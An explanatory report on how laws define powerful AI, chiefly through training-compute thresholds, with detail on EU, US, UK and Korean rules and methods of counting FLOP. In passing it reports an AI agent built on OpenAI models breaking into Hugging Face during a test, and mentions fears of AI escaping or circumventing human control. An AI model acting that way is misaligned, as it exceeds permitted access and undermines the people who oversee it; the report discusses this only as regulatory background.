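# Defining "powerful AI" for regulation: compute, capability, autonomy and data access as legal thresholds

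## What does a legal definition of powerful AI have to do?

A legal definition of powerful AI determines which AI models, products or companies a law covers. Most AI systems in use, such as spam filters, route planners and software that sorts photographs, have limited abilities. A much smaller group of models can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have passed or proposed rules for this group, mostly because they fear these models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control. The rules need a test that separates these models from other AI, and lawmakers have not agreed on one.

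The proposed tests measure different things. The best known is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others depend on what a model can do, the size of the company behind it, how far a system acts without a person approving each step, its role in decisions about people, or whether it has access to sensitive personal data such as health and financial records.

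### Why a law needs a definition before it can impose duties

A duty to test a product or report its failures has no effect until companies can tell whether it covers their products. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when a law leaves this unclear. ("Frontier model" is a common name for a general-purpose model among the most advanced of its time.) Some companies waste money following rules that don't apply to them, while others break the law without knowing it and face punishment. The public is also harmed by weaker compliance, higher enforcement costs, more lawsuits over the scope of the rule and less protection from the risk that prompted it.

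A definition from computer science may not work in law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, separates three purposes for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. Researchers can define "artificial general intelligence" loosely and argue for years about whether any machine qualifies, but an inspector needs a definition precise enough to decide promptly whether a company owes a safety report. The legal definition also determines how far a regulator's authority reaches, so a wording error can leave an agency with no power over the product that worried the legislature.

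The same review notes that judges in many countries read a legal term by its ordinary meaning. They may therefore understand "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" differently from engineers. Drafters usually deal with this by defining the term in the law itself, after which the choice of label hardly matters. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, regulated "covered models", a phrase that had no meaning beyond the bill's definition.

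### Model, system and developer

A law can apply its test to the model, the system or the developer. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the product that someone builds on one or more models, including its instructions, safeguards and connections to other software. The developer is the company that makes the model.

Suppose a large company trains a language model and sells access to it. A ten-person firm buys access, connects the model to employers' inboxes, writes instructions for ranking job applicants, and sells the result as a hiring assistant.

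If the law defines models, the test is whether the underlying language model meets the threshold. The duties fall on the large company, whether its customers use the model to rank applicants or write poems. The ten-person firm has no duties because it didn't train a model. If the law defines systems, the test applies to the hiring assistant itself. The law may cover the assistant because it affects people's livelihoods, even if the model inside is unremarkable, and the duties fall on the small firm and perhaps the employers too. If the law defines developers by revenue or research spending, it covers everything the large company makes, including its minor models, but not a start-up with an equally capable model.

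Real laws mix these objects. The EU AI Act has one category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and another for "high-risk" systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, involves all three. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The first condition concerns the model, and the second concerns how the product reaches the market and how much the company makes from it.

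The choice of object determines who bears the legal burden, and people disagree about who should. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticised existing UK law for not targeting the companies that create AI systems. It found that these companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their products, even though these users often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a fault. The committee argued that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That principle favours a definition of models or developers where the danger arises in training. It gives less support to such a definition where the danger comes from a particular use, which the ten-person firm in the example understands better than its supplier does.

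### Proxies and the two kinds of error

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an easily measured proxy for the risk that legislatures care about. Developers who use more compute tend to get more capable models, and more capable models tend to have more capacity for harm. Both tendencies have exceptions, which add up, so compute is a less reliable guide to risk than to capability.

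Suppose a law is meant to regulate models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and it covers every model above a certain compute line. Of the 100 models on the market, 20 are above the line, but only 6 of those could give real help with the laboratory biology. Two small models below the line, trained mostly on biological data, could help just as much. The law is over-inclusive because it covers 14 models that don't pose the targeted risk, and under-inclusive because it misses the 2 small models that do. Raising the line would exempt some of the 14 but might also exempt some of the 6. Lowering it far enough to cover the 2 small models would probably also cover dozens of harmless ones.

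Executive Order 14110 set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for general-purpose models. President Biden issued the order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Proxies can also become less accurate over time, and *Legal Considerations* gives two reasons. Better training methods allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses more and more of the systems it was meant to cover. And once a measure becomes a legal target, the people subject to it have reason to change what is measured without changing what it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Arms control provides an older example of the same problem. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its drafters banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet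 Union then developed a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon through space on part of an orbit, which, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes, was strictly speaking not "in orbit".

Drafters can choose whether to guard more against a definition that leaves gaps, which exposes the public, or one that covers too much, which burdens developers. The California Senate's May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model above a compute line, and also any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. An efficient future model below the line would therefore still fall under the law. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that were above the compute line and had cost more than $100 million to train. At 2024 prices the cost test made no difference,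 because any model above the line would have cost more than that. As computing became cheaper, however, the test would have exempted models that crossed the compute line for less.

A definition can cover too little because of its wording, as well as because it uses a bad proxy. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal.) The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents that occur outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. On its face, the bill's definition therefore excludes that breach.

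A law could define powerful AI by its risk instead of using proxies. In principle this is the most accurate approach, since a highly capable but demonstrably safe model would not be covered. But *Legal Considerations* argues that risk is even harder to measure than capability. It also raises the possibility of targeting unfamiliar models, much as American chemicals law treats a substance as "new" and requires a licence for it if it is not on the regulator's list. A model would leave the "frontier" category once regulators understood it. Someone would still have to decide when a model is well enough understood, probably by using a proxy or relying on a regulator's judgement.

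### What makes one definition better than another

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* summarises the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's view that a good legal definition is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review adds "ex ante clarity", meaning that a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a given model will fall under the rule. Based on these criteria, and on considerations of enforcement and cost, a legal definition of powerful AI should have seven qualities.

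- The test tracks the risk, with few errors in either direction.
- It is measurable, so that two competent people who apply it to the same model get the same answer.
- It gives that answer before training, or at least before release. A developer who learns afterwards that a rule applied cannot go back and take precautions during training.
- Outsiders can check the result without relying on the company's word.
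- It is hard to game. A developer should not be able to drop below the line by changing a detail that leaves the danger as it was.
- It is durable, and stays sensible as the technology changes.
- It is cheap for small firms. A start-up well outside the intended group should be able to establish that in an afternoon.

A House of Commons committee that took evidence from AI developers in 2026 heard that they would not release unsafe models. It also heard, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, which is a reason for outside checks. A definition also has to last, and the standard example of one that did not comes from US export controls in the 1990s. These defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, with a first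 limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that limit, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade.

These qualities conflict. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can verify it fairly easily, but compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A capability test measures risk more directly, but it usually has to wait until the model exists. Which weakness is acceptable depends partly on the duty the definition triggers. A duty to file a form that takes an hour can rest on a crude test, because it does little harm to developers who are included unnecessarily, but a power to halt development needs a much better test.

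### Statute or regulator

Who writes the definition affects how well it lasts. A legislature passes a statutory definition as part of an act, while a government agency makes a regulatory definition as part of a rule, normally under powers granted by statute.

Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures and can employ specialists, so they are better at writing detailed rules and revising them. Statutes are slow and politically difficult to pass, but that process gives them democratic legitimacy, and courts have fewer grounds for striking them down. An agency can generally clarify a statute's wording or fill in its gaps, but not override it. *Legal Considerations* therefore finds merit in having the legislature define the general category and an agency set and update the technical test, within legal limits that vary by country.

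Legal definitions vary considerably in how much they leave to regulators. Executive Order 14110 described "dual-use foundation models" broadly, by their ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, and told the Department of Commerce to write the technical conditions and keep them current. A compute figure applied in the meantime. SB 1047 would have given a state agency much less discretion. The agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but changing the $100 million cost floor would have required a new act. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold and to supplement the accompanying benchmarks.

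### "Powerful AI" as political language: the United Kingdom

"Powerful AI" is a politician's phrase. The laws and bills above use the terms "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", "dual-use foundation models" or "covered models". British politicians have long used the looser phrase without defining it.

In July 2024 the new Labour government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report of June 2025, described a narrow bill that would have made companies submit language models like ChatGPT to the state's AI Security Institute for testing. It said ministers had postponed the bill to stay in step with the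 Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, and had promised a "comprehensive" bill for the next session. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece from early 2026, noted that some 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in that session's programme either.

Ministers still use the word "powerful", but they now refer to AI "systems" instead of "models". In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressed the companies behind the "world's most powerful AI systems" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The change of wording can go unnoticed in a speech, but in a statute it would move duties from one set of companies to another. A policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected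 that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. At about the same time Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A technology lawyer whom Breese quotes called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim, which is different from a ban.

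One bill before Parliament tries to turn the political idea into a legal term. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 without government backing, and bills of this kind rarely become law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", defined as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities responsible. This definition by risk names what the bill's supporters fear, but a developer could not know before training whether a model would qualify, and an inspector would have no agreed measurement to make afterwards. The bill would also have the state monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could contribute to such a system, and identifying those would probably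 still require measurable proxies.

At the end of 2026, the government's position is to wait for other countries. Its November reply to the human rights committee did not commit to an AI bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four safeguards for that agreement, including human control and independent checks on developers, but does not mention an AI bill. When asked about a bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports no timetable for domestic legislation. The Commons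 committee that heard from the developers wants a bill in the next session, without waiting for a treaty. It lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, and the first is the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds.

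## How do laws count training compute, and where do they draw the line?

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models have mostly used training compute thresholds. The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, and several other laws use 10^26. Methods of counting these operations differ in what they include.

Laws count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The count is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the EU line in a week would take roughly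 53,000 A100s.

### Why compute predicts capability

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing its prediction with the real text, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The size of its errors is called the loss. Over the range researchers have measured, each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by a roughly similar proportion. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and developers can use them to forecast the loss of a large model fairly well by training several much smaller ones.

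A developer can use extra compute to train a model with more parameters or to train it on more data, and each amount of compute has a best balance between the two. Training compute combines both in one number, so a law can set a single threshold instead of one for each.

A model's practical ability usually improves as its loss falls, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think the scoring produces such jumps, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. But according to the article, exact answers are often what matters. Either way, legislatures can use compute as a fair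 guide to a model's general ability, but not to tell when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

### Estimating a model's compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

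Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table gives the same estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California that was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Each Evo 2 token is one letter of genetic code.

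| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

DeepSeek-V3 shows why N has to be the active parameters. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a small part of the network. Using the total in the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU line, while the operations actually performed come to a third of that line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the short formula only for some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other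 designs, the Commission's more general rule multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass.

The formula also excludes compute used after the main training run, so the figures in the table are closer to a minimum than to the total a regulator might count.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, which took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

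Developers covered by the EU Act may use either method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about this imprecision, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. This is reassuring for the policy as a whole, but less so for a company whose model is close to the threshold.

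### The lines in law

The table sets out the main compute lines.

| Law | Line | Status at the end of 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative, from the Commission's guidelines) | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
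| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 (a presumption in the Act) | Same dates | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | Revoked January 2025 | The same reports |
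| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | A published report on each new model and reports of serious incidents, with further duties for developers with high revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | For large developers, a published safety framework and incident reports |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, and a system for handling safety incidents |

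Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is above the EU's systemic-risk line of 10^25 and below all the lines at 10^26. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26.

President Biden's October 2023 order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs above the threshold. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had a separate reporting duty, with a limit set in operations per second.

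The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because a model trained only on genetic sequences can be useful for biological design at a much smaller scale. No other row of the table has a separate threshold for biology. Evo 2, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations, would have been about 22 times over the biological threshold and far below the general one, but it came out in February 2025, a month too late for the order to apply. It is also below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Although it is well above the EU's 10^23 threshold, it probably isn't a general-purpose model in the EU's sense, because it does not generate language, images or video.

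Under the European Commission's criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the threshold on eight models of roughly one billion parameters, which it estimated took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. It had proposed a lower figure in its consultation, but raised it because several of the models behind that proposal were non-commercial research projects. Neither the compute threshold nor the output condition is conclusive. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech meets both, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it does one narrow task.

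The 10^25 line has a firmer legal basis because it is in the Act itself. A model above it is presumed to have capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, which is a separate test that the Act largely leaves to later rules to define. The developer can contest the presumption but carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by showing that it has put safeguards in place, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

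A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the deadline runs from when it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate total training compute before the main run begins, because they allocate chips and money well in advance. Companies that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring compute, since later training can still take the model over it.

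Both EU figures remain in use. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave 10^23 as the current indicative threshold in July, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the basic duties for general-purpose models survived the summer's amendments to the Act. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the systemic-risk threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. However, an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

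### What goes into the total

Developers train a modern model in several stages. Pre-training on a huge body of data gives it general ability. Fine-tuning then trains it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring process rewards the better attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters accordingly. Developers may also use synthetic data, training material that an AI model generated.

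Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU Act counts "cumulative" compute, and its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must include the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges existing models or starts from another model's weights, it must also include the compute that produced the original weights.

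The Commission also lists what developers can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations, which do not improve the model
- research experiments that only taught the staff something
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from, a technique called distillation

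Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1.2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^24 on generating private training data. It spends another 2.5 × 10^24 on evaluations and abandoned experiments. The EU AI Act counts the first three amounts, which total 1.02 × 10^25, just over its threshold of 10^25. Counting only pre-training would put the model 20% below the threshold, while counting all of the computation would bring the total to 1.27 × 10^25.

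Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to classify. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention it by name. Updating the model's parameters plainly counts, and training a separate reward model plainly does not. It is less clear whether to count the compute the model uses to produce its attempts, which can be a large part of the stage's compute. The rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that this counts too, including the failed attempts, but a developer close to the threshold would want written confirmation. California's SB 53 is more explicit, at least for the stage as a whole, because its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

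Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe how performance depends on pre-training compute, so they see no empirical basis for a threshold on the cumulative total. They add that fine-tuning changes the total little, usually adding around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting compute each time would be a heavy burden.

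The last point is strong, and the EU deals with it through a separate rule for customers. The second depends on how developers divide their compute, which can change. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a pre-training count would record only half of the total. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They conclude that regulators should allow for this when they choose the threshold and when they test the finished model. A cumulative count doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes the small amount of compute these improvements use but doesn't measure the large gain in ability they bring.

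### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's threshold for a new model with systemic risk. To use that much compute, a company modifying Llama would have to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the one-third test.

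The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have affected developers modifying large and small models differently. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, a third of the relevant legal threshold applies instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

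The modifier's duties then depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document its changes and the training data it used for them. If the original had systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and the full set of safety duties applies. A company can also create a systemic-risk model from one that was below the line. For example, if a company started with DeepSeek-V3's weights and trained them for another 7 × 10^24 operations, it would add more than twice the original's compute. Under the Commission's counting rules, the combined total would be about 1.03 × 10^25, just over the line.

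### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available metric for an initial selection of models, but a bad one for deciding what developers must ultimately do about them. They base this on six properties of compute.

They call the first property, compute's link to risk through capability, the most important and perhaps the most controversial. Besides the danger of misuse, they point out that more people come to rely on a more capable model, so its failures do more harm. They concede that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk" and expect it to become even cruder if AI development moves away from the scaling laws.

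Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the model's design or from hardware records, whereas a set of capability tests produces many numbers and the tests go out of date.

Supporters of compute thresholds also think the thresholds are hard to evade. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less useful, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. The EU's counting rules weaken this argument somewhat, because they don't count the compute behind a parent model. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model that learned from its outputs and has a far lower total.

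The biggest difference between compute and the other measures is probably that compute can be estimated before training begins. Companies have their own reasons to estimate it carefully when a run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so a law can require protection against theft from the first day of training.

Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chip time for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. These estimates rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and earlier experiments. University groups and most start-ups were therefore well below a 10^26 threshold, but the amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so that protection weakens over time.

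The remaining property is that outsiders can verify the figure, which the next part takes up.

Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute is a crude but convenient measure, crossing a compute threshold should have modest consequences. The company should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. A law can require some precautions at the outset, as long as the company can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. EU law already treats large online platforms in a similar way. A service with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its systemic risks, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because problems such as biased hiring tools and copyright breaches matter whatever the size of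 the model.

The laws in the table mostly fit this advice. Their compute thresholds mainly trigger reporting, testing and planning requirements, and none of the laws bans a model for its size. The critics' case against compute is strongest where a threshold is used for more than this or has to stay fixed for years.

### Who can check the figure

Anyone can calculate the training compute of an open model whose developer has published its parameter and training token counts. For a closed model, outsiders need other evidence, most likely from the company that rents out the chips. Heim and Koessler point out that this company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

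A developer that rents 8,000 H100 chips for 60 days could perform at most about 4.1 × 10^25 operations at the speed the Commission used in its example, or about 1.6 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The company renting out the chips could therefore say with some confidence that the run was above the EU line and below 10^26. It would need to know the numerical precision of the arithmetic, because chips run faster at low precision and the Commission counts every operation equally.

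Rental records show how long the chips ran, but not how much of that time went on training that counts and how much on evaluations or abandoned experiments that don't. A regulator needs the developer's own logs to tell these apart. There is no outside provider to ask if the developer owns its data centres, and each provider has only part of the record when a developer divides its training among several. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, distinguishes checking the runs that developers have declared from detecting those they haven't, and finds difficulties with both. It also calls for standard estimation methods, since compute is hard to count consistently for complex model designs.

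In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, including logs, and can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. It first used its power to request information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq does not mention any that asked a developer to prove its compute figure.

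## Where do compute thresholds go wrong?

Researchers disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions in the literature: that thresholds are desirable if they are well designed, that lawmakers should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk, and that they may be workable when combined with measures closer to the risk. Much of the disagreement is about how AI development has changed. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, and more pre-training usually meant a better model. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable.

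### The same ability for less compute

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, an improvement that researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of removing duplicates from training data. Training on the smaller dataset takes fewer operations, so if performance doesn't suffer, the developer reaches the same level of ability with less compute.

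Suppose the first model that can give real help with a cyberattack takes 10^26 operations to train. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to match that model with a tenth of the compute. Estimates of how much efficiency improves each year include about 3 times, about 6 times, and between 16 and 60 times. At those rates, the tenfold reduction would take about 25 months, about 15 months, and between 7 and 10 months, respectively.

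| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 years |

Some of this spread probably comes from disagreement about what counts as efficiency, since better data, better designs and learning from a stronger model all reduce the compute a developer needs. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could build the cyberattack model below the EU's line of 10^25 after about two years. If it grows 60-fold each year, that would take seven months, which is less time than most parliaments need to amend an act.

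Supporters of compute thresholds accept that this happens. Heim and Koessler distinguish this gradual improvement across the field from evasion by a single developer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of thresholds at which governments could pause AI development, proposes giving regulators the power to revise the figure quickly. How often they would need to revise it depends on g. A regulator who revises the figure every two years would let it drift by a factor of 9 at the lowest estimate of g and 36 at the middle one. If g were 16, the drift would be a factor of 256, and a compute threshold would be of little use for tracking a particular ability.

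It is also unclear whether the compute threshold should fall. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise it: regulators may learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk, society may cope better with attacks and failures, and cheaper training may bring small companies under rules they cannot easily comply with. Efficiency gains also help the developers who spend the most, so the most capable models can stay above the threshold even as models below it gain older abilities.

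### More computing after training

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's performance without adding to its training compute. They can give it more inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers or acts, so that it can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts and select the best.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how far inference compute can replace training compute. Raising inference compute to 100 to 1,000 times its most economical level usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, raising it by a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000 usually reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could have an ability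 that would normally take 10^26.

The extra inference costs little if a user has only a few questions. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens takes about 10^24 operations to train. It then uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations. With 1,000 times as much inference, an answer takes 1.4 × 10^17 operations, and a user could get about seven million such answers before using as much compute as the training did. The cost would be huge for a company with millions of customers, but not for a person who wants a handful of answers about a biological weapon. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) singles out this kind of misuse as one that inference scaling could make worse.

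Ord also writes that performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and that getting past this plateau takes substantial research. The gains are largest for tasks with many steps and tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. But companies have been delaying this plateau. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

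Existing rules mostly ignore inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and a non-statutory British code, and found in September 2026 that none attaches a duty to inference. The survey leaves out California, New York and South Korea, but their compute thresholds also concern training. It calls the EU "silent", but Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties for the most advanced models, requires them to account for inference compute. Developers in the EU system therefore consider inference when they assess a model that is already above the threshold, but inference compute does not count toward reaching it.

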